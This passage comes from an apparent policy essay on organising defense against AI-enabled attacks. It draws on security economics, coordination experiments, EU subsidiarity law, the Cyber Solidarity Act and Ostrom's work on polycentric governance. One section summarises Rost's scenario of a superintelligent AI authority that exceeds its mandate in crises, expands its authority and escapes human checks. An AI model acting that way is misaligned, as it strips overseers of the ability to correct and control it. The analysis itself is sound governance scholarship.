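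Airlines are less affected, because a bag can explode on only one plane. With more careless airlines, each one's risk is spread more thinly over the others, so the threshold stays near 18 however many there are. The threshold also depends on how the members are connected. If the network of twenty split into four separate networks of five, the threshold would rise from 2.7 to 13.1 without anyone issuing a rule.

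A few early investors can sometimes bring in the rest. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security: A General Model* defines the "minimum critical coalition" as the smallest set of members whose investment makes it worthwhile for all the others to follow. Getting these members to invest is also the cheapest way to get the whole network to invest. In the network of twenty, the formula gives a coalition of seventeen when protection costs 15, because a member then invests only if at most two others remain unprotected. When protection costs 5, six members are enough. Cheaper protection therefore saves its buyers money and also reduces how many members someone has to persuade or pay.

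Once protection costs more than pL, which is 20 here, a member's best choice no longer depends on what it expects the others to do. At a cost of 25, all twenty members would still be far better off if everyone invested, but each would do even better by not investing while the others did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so assuring members that the others will invest cannot solve it.

Not every contagious risk follows this pattern. Kunreuther and Heal contrast networks with vaccination, where a person who can catch a disease only from other people has less reason to be vaccinated when everyone else has been. Hospitals may respond the same way to an attack that spreads only from hospital to hospital, which would make the last few holdouts the hardest to persuade to protect themselves.

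### What groups do when everyone depends on the lowest effort

The network model leaves open which of the two stable outcomes people will reach. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with students at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 played repeated rounds without talking. In each round every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

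0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30, and nobody could earn more by choosing a lower number. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest choice.

From the fourth round on, at least one student in each of the seven groups chose 1, and within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to that level. But when students played in fixed pairs for the same payoffs, 90% of them reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round, choices showed no clear trend.

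The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% chose 7 by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone cooperate.

A rough calculation shows why group size matters. For a student choosing between 7 and 1, 7 is the better choice if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, that takes 50% confidence in one person. In a group of sixteen, it takes about 95.5% confidence in each of the other fifteen, because 0.955¹⁵ is roughly one half.

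*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several such experiments. By the fifth round, the lowest choice was 7 in 86% of pairs but in only 18% of groups of three. It was no higher than 3 in any of the ten groups of six, and it was 1 in every group of eight or more. Group size alone did not cause these low choices. Crawford describes a related experiment in which the payoff depended on the group's median choice and on how close a student came to it. Those groups had nine members each and settled at their starting median, since one cautious student cannot lower a median the way they can lower a minimum.

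Weber notes that communication improves coordination in small groups, but large groups still find it difficult. He tested whether growing a group gradually would help. In all five groups that began with twelve students, the lowest choice fell to 1. In nine other sessions, he started with two students and gradually added newcomers, who were shown the lowest choices from all earlier rounds. Five of these nine groups kept a minimum of at least 3 for two or more rounds after reaching twelve members, and three of those five kept a minimum of 7. In three further sessions, the newcomers did not see the history, and the minimum fell to 1 in all three groups.

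The pace of growth mattered too. In another of Weber's experiments, a student acting as manager decided when to add members. All four managers added members too quickly at first, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started over, grew their groups more slowly, and reached twelve members with minimums of 6 and 7. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* describes a more decentralized way to grow, in which participants could leave or merge groups and larger groups offered economies of scale. Large groups with efficient outcomes prevailed in most communities, after small "seed" groups had set a norm of full effort.

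The participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums, without contracts, inspections or penalties. Hospitals can use all three, so they should do better than the groups that collapsed. The experiments apply most directly when members have to guess what others are doing, as is often the case in computer security, because one hospital cannot easily see whether another has installed its security fixes. For a defensive network, the results support starting with a few members that can check each other's work, then admitting others who can see the first members' record.

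### Who pays when one success is enough?

Best-shot goods fail in a different way. Suppose a software fix costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of ten countries. Together the countries would gain 100, but none will buy the fix alone.

Suppose instead that the fix is worth 40 to each country. Any of them would now gain 10 by paying, but each would rather let another pay and gain 40. If they decide at the same moment without talking, one equilibrium has each country paying just often enough that the others do equally well by paying or waiting. This happens when each country faces a one-in-four chance that somebody else pays. With two countries, each pays 25% of the time, and both wait 56% of the time. With ten, each pays only about 3% of the time and all ten wait 73% of the time, so adding capable countries makes it less likely that any of them acts.

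Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the most free riding with best-shot goods and the least with weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Their players moved in sequence, so a later player could see an earlier contribution and match it. The students in the Texas groups moved simultaneously and had to guess what the others would do, which may explain why those groups collapsed despite this finding. Weakest-link games fail mostly because players doubt that the others will contribute, while best-shot games fail when players leave the contributing to each other.

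*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI safety in general as a free-rider problem, in which each developer or state benefits from the others' investment and prefers that they pay. This description fits research into fixes and safer designs, but it fits containment less well, because a developer that neglects its own site cannot rely on its rivals to make up for it.

Large members sometimes solve the problem by paying for everyone. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) concludes that when members follow their own interests, the alliance spends too little and the larger members pay more than their proportional share. The theory concerns defense to which every member's contribution adds, but a similar logic applies when one weak or strong member determines the outcome.

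A small example produces both results. Suppose each unit of defense costs 1, and when the alliance already has G units, one more is worth v/G to an ally with a stake of v. One large ally has a stake of 9, and ten small allies have a stake of 1 each. The large ally buys 9 units. The small allies buy nothing, because a tenth unit would be worth about 0.1 to each of them. Since the stakes total 19, the alliance ought to have 19 units. It has only 9, and the large ally pays for all of them although it has less than half of the total stake.

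*International Alliances* reproduces figures from 1964 in which NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defense. The United States, with by far the largest economy, spent 9.0%, Britain 7.0%, Belgium 3.7% and Denmark 3.3%. But Turkey spent 5.8% with a smaller economy than Denmark's, and Canada spent a smaller share than the Netherlands despite having a larger economy.

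Later studies comparing NATO members' defense burdens with their national incomes found little evidence after 1967 that poorer allies were exploiting richer ones, but clear evidence after 2002. One explanation for the earlier finding is that defense spending buys private benefits as well as shared ones. A nuclear deterrent protects every ally, while troops on a border mainly protect the country behind it, and in 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on such troops. Hardening a country's own hospitals also mainly protects that country, so even small countries have some reason to pay for it. A fix that everyone can copy benefits all countries, as the deterrent does, so small countries will tend to leave it to large ones.

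A large sponsor is better than none, but the other members then depend on its priorities and on its continuing to pay. It may fund fixes for the systems its own hospitals use and ignore those common elsewhere.

### Standards, aid and pooled money

A minimum standard suits a weakest-link good when members hold back only because they doubt each other. In the network of twenty with a cost of 15, a rule that everyone must invest leaves each member better off, and each would follow it willingly once sure that the others will. A member will spend up to 2.7 even when no one else invests, so a fine of just over 12.3 for not investing would be enough to remove the doubt, and no one would have to pay it if it worked.

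Groups other than governments can also set the standard. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags transferred from any airline that did not. A group of hospitals that share a laboratory could likewise disconnect a member until it installed its fixes. Lawsuits look less promising, because a victim has to prove where the harm began, and investigators needed months to trace the Pan Am bomb. Separate insurers have little reason to offer a large discount for protection, since they would still pay when a neighbor infects their customer. A single insurer covering the whole network could require every member to invest in protection.

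Some members cannot meet a standard on their own. Fining a clinic that has no technicians leaves it with less money for security. It needs equipment, staff or a supplier who will do the work, and its better-equipped neighbors have a direct interest in paying for these. They may have to keep paying, since students in the Texas experiment who had cooperated while effort was free stopped soon after they had to pay for it again.

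Members who can comply but do not want to are harder to deal with. The world cannot disconnect itself from a country that hosts a dangerous AI system the way an association can exclude an airline. If payments fail to persuade such a country, somebody needs the power to compel it, and for weakest-link goods this is the strongest argument for a central authority. Even then, the power to inspect sites and enforce a minimum standard is much narrower than the power to run the sites. The minimum also has to outlast changes of government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that a 2023 order in the United States required developers of powerful AI to share safety details, and that this oversight disappeared after a political transition. When the good is a sum, a country that retreats subtracts only its own share, but when protection depends on the weakest member, that member's retreat lowers it for everybody.

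Best-shot goods call for pooled funding. If ten countries each value a fix at 10 and agree to pay 3 apiece, they raise the 30 it costs and each gains 7. The agreement has to bind them, or at least make each payment conditional on the others, because each country would still prefer to keep its 3. Whoever holds the fund decides how much research to buy, but universities, companies and national institutes can carry it out, and the fundholder should encourage them to try different approaches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers from many countries, holds that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than individual companies or countries. A coalition can collect contributions and set a minimum standard without controlling its members' defenses.

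## What does subsidiarity require of a defense authority?

Economic models can show when a central authority would do better than regional ones, but they need figures that mostly do not exist for defense against AI attacks. Subsidiarity gives officials a default for assigning tasks, which they must do even without those figures. A task stays with the lower body until the higher one has shown why it should move. The higher body also has a duty to help the lower one.

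An authority can meet one of these demands and fail the other. Suppose a national cyber agency publishes good advice, but a clinic has no technicians to carry it out and the agency does nothing more for it. The agency has stayed within its limits but has given the clinic little help. If it instead sends its own staff to run the clinic's computers, and keeps them there after the clinic has trained its own people, it has helped but has also absorbed work the clinic could do itself.

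### From a papal letter to Article 5

Pius XI published *Quadragesimo anno* in May 1931, forty years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on the condition of workers that began modern Catholic social teaching. Pius complained that the associations between citizens and the state had almost disappeared, and that the state was overwhelmed by the tasks it had taken over from them. Subsidiarity takes its name from the Latin *subsidium*, which means "help" and was also the Roman army's word for reserve troops.

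European lawmakers adopted mainly the limit on the higher body. The Maastricht Treaty made it a general rule in 1992. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, placed it in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union and extended it to protect regional and local as well as national government. The duty to help appears elsewhere, for example in Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the Union and its members to jointly assist a member struck by a terrorist attack or a disaster.

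The Union can act only where the treaties give it a power. Where it shares that power with its members, its lawmakers then have to establish three things:

1. Member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim, whether through national, regional or local government.
2. The Union can achieve it better, because of the scale or effects of the action.
3. The measure goes no further than the aim requires. Lawyers treat this as a separate principle, called proportionality.

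A proposal for a common European service that warns hospitals of attacks would probably meet the first two conditions. National services already warn their own hospitals, but an attack first seen in Portugal may reach Poland before the two services have shared information. A common service would see both countries at once. Proportionality would still rule out taking over the national monitoring centers if a fast channel between them would be enough.

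The word "sufficiently" makes this test harder for a center to pass than a comparison of welfare. In the two-region example with a spillover of 0.25, uniform central provision yielded welfare of 56.25 and separate provision yielded 56. A welfare comparison would favor centralizing, but under Article 5 the regions would keep the task if 56 was sufficient.

### Three yellow cards

National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft EU law by sending a reasoned opinion on why it breaches subsidiarity. Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for drafts on police and criminal justice, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has to review the draft. This procedure is called a "yellow card" because the Commission may still keep the draft unchanged if it gives reasons.

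Parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, over a draft on the right to strike known as Monti II. Rost recounts that twelve parliaments objected and the Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because the draft lacked political support among governments, not because the parliaments were right. He also cites legal scholars Fabbrini and Granat, who found that the parliaments mostly objected to the policy itself rather than to the choice to act at EU level.

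Parliaments reached the threshold twice more, and the Commission kept its draft both times. In 2013 they objected to a European public prosecutor's office, which a group of member states later set up without the others. In 2016 they objected to new rules on workers sent temporarily by their employers to another member state, and the Union adopted those rules in 2018. Parliaments have therefore been able to use subsidiarity to make the Commission review a draft, but not to stop a law that the Commission and most governments wanted.

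### A defense law under the test

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The *Cyber Solidarity Act* (Regulation 2025/38) repeats that rule in its first article and then divides the remaining work.

| Task | What the Union does | What member states do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks | Helps pay for monitoring centers, called cyber hubs | Decide whether to take part, and run the hubs |
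| Testing critical organizations | Chooses sectors and offers grants | Decide whether to take part, and review what the organizations fix |
| Responding to serious incidents | Hires private response teams and decides on requests for them | Respond first, and ask for help if they need it |
| Reviewing major incidents | Studies what happened and makes recommendations | Decide what to change at home |

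The European Union finances the hubs through matching grants. It pays up to half the cost of buying and running equipment for a national hub. For a cross-border hub, which requires at least three states, it pays up to three-quarters of the purchase cost and half the running cost. The higher rate for shared equipment fits the economic argument that a center should pay more where more of the benefit spills over to other states. A state that takes money for its national hub but does not join a cross-border hub within two years can get no further support of this kind.

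The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2024), as adopted, relies mainly on funding because it makes little compulsory. According to its preamble, national hubs may ask companies for data, but the act gives them no power to enforce the request. States that join a cross-border hub commit to sharing relevant information with its other members, but they may withhold anything whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests, which could include details of the most serious attacks.

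The most ambitious part of the act is the Cybersecurity Reserve, which provides expert help from private security companies that the Union selects in advance. The act created the reserve in February 2025. The Union decides how much help to buy and oversees it, while the companies do the work. This separates provision from production, as it did for the cities that bought policing from Los Angeles County.

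If the town hospital were in an EU country, it could not ask the Reserve for help directly. The national incident-response team would first have to take all appropriate measures, then send a request through the country's official contact point describing the damage, the risk of spread to other states and what it had already done. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the Reserve, and the country must receive an answer within 48 hours. When several requests arrive together, their priority depends on factors such as the severity of the incident, the type of organization affected, the danger to other countries and the efforts each applicant has made. The national team keeps its role throughout and must report on the results within two months of the end of the support.

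The amounts are small. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) gives a figure of €36 million, or about €1.3 million per member state if split equally. The money comes from a budget of roughly €44.5 million for 2025 to 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Statement by the Commission* (2024). To fund cybersecurity more broadly, lawmakers moved €65 million from the AI part of the same digital program and €22 million from its budget for advanced digital skills. Companies can convert expert days not needed for emergencies into exercises or training, so the money still strengthens local defenders in years with few emergencies.

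The Union also helps countries over which it has no such authority. Moldova gained access to the Reserve, and the Council later approved access for Ukraine, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine*. An associated country must give the Commission information about its cyber defenses before it receives support, but it can keep managing them itself.

### How well did the Union justify it?

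The European Commission's *Proposal for a Cyber Solidarity Act* (2023) gave two main reasons for acting at Union level. Incidents spread across borders, so member states could not achieve the aims alone, and common action would avoid duplicated effort. The proposal also argued that the measures were proportionate because states would keep their responsibilities for national security and criminal investigation. These reasons are sensible, but they support some parts of the law better than others.

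Pooling response teams saves money, which is a better argument for the Reserve than cross-border spread. Spread is a good reason to share warnings but a weaker reason to share teams, since a country could hire its own. Suppose each of the 27 member states has a one in ten chance of needing an outside team in a given month, independently of the others. If each kept its own team, they would pay for 27, whereas a shared pool of seven would be enough in more than 99% of months. But the saving depends on the incidents being independent. If one attacker struck all 27 countries at once, a pool of seven would leave 20 of them without a team.

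The European Commission's four-paragraph subsidiarity statement contains no estimate of costs or savings, although a protocol to the treaties requires lawmakers to support subsidiarity claims with figures wherever possible. The Commission also skipped an impact assessment because it considered the matter urgent. The proposal took twenty months to become law, so a rapid assessment could have run alongside the negotiations without delaying them.

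Subsidiarity only partly explains the act's restraint. The proposal relied mainly on a treaty article about the competitiveness of European industry, which allows the Union to support its members but not to harmonize their laws, so lawmakers could hardly have made the hubs compulsory. Compulsory security duties for hospitals and other important organizations come from a separate law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022. Together, the two laws resemble the combination that suits a weakest-link good, with a minimum standard for everyone and help for those who struggle to meet it. But the help goes only to states that ask for it, and a state with a weak national team may be slow to notice that it needs any.

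### Efficient defense and self-government

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about the right level, because they value local control for different reasons. Rost, following the political philosopher Andreas Føllesdal, distinguishes two. The first is efficient allocation, meaning that authority should lie at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. The second is self-government, meaning that it is valuable for communities to decide matters that primarily affect them, even when a higher body would decide better.

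The two reasons usually support the same arrangement, but they can conflict in an emergency. Suppose a national agency can spot spreading malware sooner than the hospital's two technicians and can cut the hospital off from all networks within minutes. On grounds of efficiency, the agency should decide when to disconnect it. But disconnection also stops appointments and sends ambulances to the next town, and the town's residents live with the consequences. They may prefer to run some risk of infection to keep the emergency room open, and an official in the capital has no better claim to make that choice than they do.

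A town's claim to govern itself is weaker where the risk falls on others. Malware in the hospital's server also endangers the laboratory it shares with three other towns, and self-government does not give one town the right to decide for its neighbors. The neighbors need someone to cut the link to the laboratory, but they have much less interest in whether the hospital's appointment system stays on. The agency could therefore control the connections between networks while the hospital controlled its own machines. This would be a little slower than giving the agency control of everything, and some attacks would get further as a result. How much delay to accept is a political judgment, because efficiency and self-government can't be measured in the same unit.

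Self-government also depends on local skill. If the agency does all the work for ten years, the hospital will probably lose its technicians and the town will forget how to oversee them. An honest official would then find that the town cannot sufficiently protect its hospital, and the transfer would appear justified by an inability it had caused. Help that builds local skill, such as training provided with unused Reserve days, guards against this as a legal limit on the agency cannot.

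### When the higher body is a company or a machine

Article 5 binds the Union's institutions, but a hospital may depend far more on a software supplier or an AI company than on any government. If one company's AI system monitors most of a country's hospitals, the company's managers can decide which threats count as urgent and which customers to serve first, without ever having to show that the hospitals could not have done this themselves.

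The Catholic tradition has worried about private power as well as the state. In *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), Pius XI condemned the despotic economic power of a few people, who often managed money they did not own. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) concerns the protection of the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, which links it to the series of encyclicals that produced the principle of subsidiarity. Applied to AI companies, the 1931 doctrine would favor arrangements in which a hospital can change suppliers, keep its own records and run essential services if the company withdraws. It would also count against a government that broke a private monopoly only to take it over.

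In his preprint, Rost imagines a higher body that is itself a superintelligent AI system with one defined job, such as watching for threats to human survival or checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep every power they have not expressly delegated. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job, since no institutional design would help much if it did not.

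Even on these favorable terms, Rost finds structural failures on four of his six standards, including subsidiarity. For almost any task, the system could show that lower bodies are not up to it. Legislatures might delegate more to it because it had done well. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and its success would make later approval likely. It could also find real connections between its own field and others, and claim authority over those too. Rost proposes a constitution that makes delegation hard, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle boundaries. He regards this as a difficult but familiar design problem.

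He is less hopeful about legitimacy and freedom from domination. When a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still question its officials and appoint new ones, so other checks remain when one is weak. Citizens could not follow a superintelligent authority's reasons, legislators could not judge its answers, and neither group could tell when to contest its decisions. The checks would fail together because they all depend on people being able to evaluate what the authority does.

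The argument assumes that the AI system is much more capable than the institutions below it, but the duty to help those institutions is a reason to narrow the gap first. If national agencies could do the job well enough with strong AI tools of their own, the case for an AI authority above them would fail. This reply is strongest for tasks that demand skill, such as finding intrusions, and weaker for checking a treaty between rivals, who may each have a capable system and distrust the other's. Even then, the rivals could try a jointly run inspectorate with limited access before handing authority to a machine.

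### A weak test with a useful default

Critics call the test vague, and they have a point. The test does not specify how to measure "sufficiently" or "better", and in practice officials often decide what they want and look for reasons later. The Monti II opinions suggest that parliaments do the same when they want to oppose a proposal.

Courts have not made the principle much more precise. In the three decades after the Maastricht Treaty, the EU's Court of Justice annulled no laws for breaching subsidiarity. It generally asked only whether lawmakers had made an obvious error. In a 1997 case about bank deposit guarantees, it even accepted reasons that did not mention subsidiarity by name. Judges are understandably reluctant to replace a legislature's forecast with their own, and they have more reason for caution in defense cases, where much of the evidence may be secret.

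A more serious objection is that the principle can support centralization as easily as resist it. Almost any AI attack can cross a border, so a center can nearly always claim that lower bodies cannot cope alone. If officials apply the test to "cybersecurity" as a whole, it will probably favor central control. They get a more useful answer by applying it to one defensive function at a time. The danger to other countries may justify a common warning channel, but that does not mean the same body should manage a hospital's backups. For each function, officials also need to consider whether the lower body could cope if it had more money, staff or equipment. If so, the center should supply those and leave the decision with the lower body.

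Subsidiarity can be used to place the burden of proof on the central authority. An authority that wants the power to disconnect hospitals would have to publish the harm it expects to prevent, the weaker measures it has considered and when the power would end. If publishing details would help attackers, it could show them to a parliamentary committee with the right to see secret files. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the decision to disconnect would stay with the hospital.

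That default can do harm when an attack is already under way and proof would take months. A legislature could then grant a power on thin evidence, with an expiry date, and require the full reasons before renewing it. The Cyber Solidarity Act already includes some of the procedures this would need. The European Union has to review the Reserve's priorities every two years, and reports from countries that have used the Reserve could supply the figures the Commission left out in 2023.

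## Has polycentric governance worked where it was tested?

Leaving tasks with local bodies by default makes sense only if those bodies usually do them reasonably well. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues spent decades checking whether they do, first in water supply and policing, and later in forests, fisheries and irrigation. The police studies are the closest comparison to defense, because police also protect people from opponents who choose their targets.

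### Small police forces against large ones

In the early 1970s, the push to merge metropolitan governments extended to the police. According to *Police Patrol in Metropolitan Areas* (Parks 1976), reformers claimed that fragmented policing performed poorly. They also expected large departments to achieve economies of scale.

Ostrom's group tested these claims in Indianapolis. They compared each of three suburbs that had their own small police forces (Beech Grove, Lawrence and Speedway) with a similar nearby neighborhood patrolled by the much larger city force. Because the residents were alike, differences in service probably came from how the police were organized. Interviewers asked residents to rate the service and to say whether they had been victims of crime, whether they had called the police and how quickly officers had come. The small forces did as well as the city force or better on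 nearly every measure.

Because a single city is weak evidence, the group carried out similar studies in Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Elinor Ostrom (2010) reports in *Beyond Markets and States* that they never found a large centralized department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods on multiple measures. Her earlier work on California's water industry suggests some reasons. Small and medium-sized cities were better at keeping track of performance and costs. A small community that bought services by contract, as Lakewood did, could also change the contract if it was dissatisfied, an option that a neighborhood inside a big city did not have.

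Ostrom, Roger Parks and Gordon Whitaker then studied whole metropolitan areas. In a random sample of 80, they found 1,454 agencies, about 18 per area, that patrolled, controlled traffic, or investigated burglaries or homicides. More than two-thirds were municipal police departments, and the rest included county sheriffs, state police, and campus and park police. According to *Decision-Related Research on the Organization of Service Delivery Systems in Metropolitan Areas*, the researchers also recorded staffing, spending, legal structure, and how each area arranged support services such as radio, pretrial detention, recruit training and crime laboratories.

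Two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, though the reformers would have expected a lot of duplicated work with 18 agencies in one area. *Patterns of metropolitan policing* describes how the agencies divided the work among themselves. Local forces patrolled and investigated minor crimes, while county agencies usually handled homicides. About 70% of agencies provided radio communications, often on shared frequencies, but most areas had a single detention facility that all the local forces used.

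The researchers also measured technical efficiency, meaning how much output an agency gets from its staff and equipment. For direct services such as patrol, the most efficient forces in areas with many forces produced more from the same resources than the most efficient forces in areas with few. But for radio communications and crime laboratories, areas were more efficient when a few producers served everyone. Agencies also shared recruit training, though Ostrom's summary does not list it among the services that gained in efficiency.

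The best number of producers therefore differed between police tasks in the same city. This is probably because patrol depends on knowing the streets, while a crime laboratory needs expensive equipment that would sit idle most of the time in a small town. Hospital cybersecurity has a similar mix of tasks. A hospital's own technicians know which machines they can safely switch off during an operation, but few hospitals see enough new malware to justify having their own laboratory to analyze it.

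These studies have several weaknesses as evidence about defense. Nobody assigned police forces to neighborhoods at random, and some families may have moved to a suburb because they liked its police. Residents can report fairly accurately whether someone burgled their house, but their ratings of the police may partly reflect how friendly the officers were. Most of the crimes were relatively minor, and small forces could leave the hardest cases to the county. Their good results came from a system that included larger agencies, and might not hold if small forces had to do everything themselves.

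The efficiency finding also doesn't show how well polycentric governance provides a weakest-link good, because it compares the best forces in each kind of area. An attacker who can enter through any hospital on a network will look for the one with the worst security. An area with 18 forces could have both the most efficient force in the country and the least competent.

Later evidence on community policing, which tried to bring officers closer to the neighborhoods they served, is less encouraging. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) notes that the Bloomington findings supported the idea, but that later research found its widespread adoption generally ineffective and often unsustainable. The article attributes this to the strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. This explanation suits supporters of polycentric governance because it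 leaves the original findings intact. But if it is right, a practice that works in police forces that answer to their residents may stop working when other levels of government promote it everywhere.

### Eight principles for shared resources

Ostrom's best-known research concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater. People are hard to exclude from these resources, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had managed them on their own for long periods, in some cases centuries. The specific rules varied too much between communities to provide a single model, so she proposed eight general principles that the lasting systems seemed to share.

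*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles against 77 cases from 91 later studies. It split three of the principles in two and noted whether each element was present in the communities that succeeded and in those that failed. The totals in the table vary because many case reports did not mention every element.

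| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
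| 4. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties that rise with the offense | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments respect the users' right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested layers of organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

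The clearest difference between successes and failures was whether monitors were accountable. Two forests in Nepal described by Cox and colleagues illustrate this. In Jylachitti, the villagers hired two guards, paid them with contributions from every household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much timber by the end of the study. The municipality had also banned all harvesting there, even of the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had traditionally collected, and few people obeyed.

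Nested layers, the principle closest to nested authorities, had the weakest support. They were present in 87% of the successes but also in 65% of the failures, and they were the only element whose link with success was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding regional and national layers above a badly run local system does not seem to fix it reliably.

However, the result may understate the value of nesting. Most of the communities were small, and a village that controls its whole forest has less need for a higher body than one that shares a river with fifty others. Governments may also add layers because a local system is already in trouble. Similarly, a study of 95 community-managed forests in India found that guards were associated with worse forests, and the researchers concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards when their forests were in poor condition.

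Early in her career, Ostrom studied a groundwater basin on the California coast where companies, cities and other users were pumping out so much water that the sea was seeping in. The users met every month in a private water association, where they argued over who was to blame. They also faced each other in court, and they went to the legislature and then to voters to create a special district to replenish the basin. They worked out much of the solution themselves, but they also needed higher layers, in this case a court and a legislature that none of them controlled. Berkes draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature on commons in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, finding that neither purely local nor purely higher-level management works well alone.

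Overall, the review gives the principles fairly good support. The 91 studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from work without systematic field data. Studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97, slightly higher than the 3.60 for studies that tested them openly. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers found the principles because they already knew them.

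It is less clear whether the principles apply on a larger scale. Cox and colleagues think several plausibly do, including fair cost-sharing and ways to settle disputes, but they did not analyze any large systems. Several critics cited in their review doubt that rules drawn from villages can work for a globalized economy. These doubts matter here because defense against AI attacks needs cooperation between countries as well as between neighboring towns.

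### When missing a target means disaster

A fishery usually declines gradually, so its users have time to notice and change their rules. Some shared risks have a threshold, and a group that falls slightly short of it may lose everything. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues created a game to study how people behave in that situation in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008).

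Each player in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120 by the end. If it did, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the money in the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group missed the target, all its players risked losing the rest of their money. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for a final ten. Five groups reached the target at the 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%.

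The payoffs help explain the failures at lower risk. A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 at 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Players who cared only about money had no reason to reach the target at 10%, and at 50% they could expect the same amount either way. At 90% everyone had a strong reason to cooperate, but half the groups failed.

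In a later version of the game, described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects. Communication helped cooperative players keep going when their group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behavior of committed free riders. In another version, described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between €20 and €60, and the effort was unfairly distributed. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports that poorer players contributed a disproportionate share. A defensive fund that relied on voluntary contributions could therefore take too much from small clinics.

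### One global enforcer or many local ones?

Penalties might move committed free riders if talking does not, but somebody has to pay for enforcement. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) models whether one enforcement body for everybody works better than a separate one for each group.

The model has 100 players, who repeatedly form groups of four. Each starts with 1 unit of money. Contributors pay 0.1 toward their group's target, and free riders pay nothing. Enforcers pay the same 0.1 plus 0.03 for a body that fines free riders 0.3. A group meets its target if at least three of its four members pay. If it misses the target, there is a risk of disaster, set here at 20%. The expected earnings are:

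| Player | Group meets its target | Group misses its target |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider who escapes the fine | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Contributor | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Enforcer | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Free rider who pays the fine | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Free riders do best if there is no fine and worst if there is one. Players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch strategies at random. The outcome therefore depends on how often an enforcement body exists.

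The global body needs 25 enforcers among the 100 players to work. If that many appear by chance, it fines every free rider, and free riding soon disappears. Enforcers still give up 0.03 to maintain the body, so they earn slightly less than contributors, and players gradually switch from enforcing to contributing. When the number of enforcers falls below 25, the body stops working for everyone at once and free riding returns.

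A local body also needs a quarter of its members, which in a group of four is one person. If only ten of the 100 players were enforcers, a global body would not exist, but about 35% of randomly formed groups would contain at least one enforcer and could fine their free riders. Local enforcement therefore declines gradually as enforcers become rarer.

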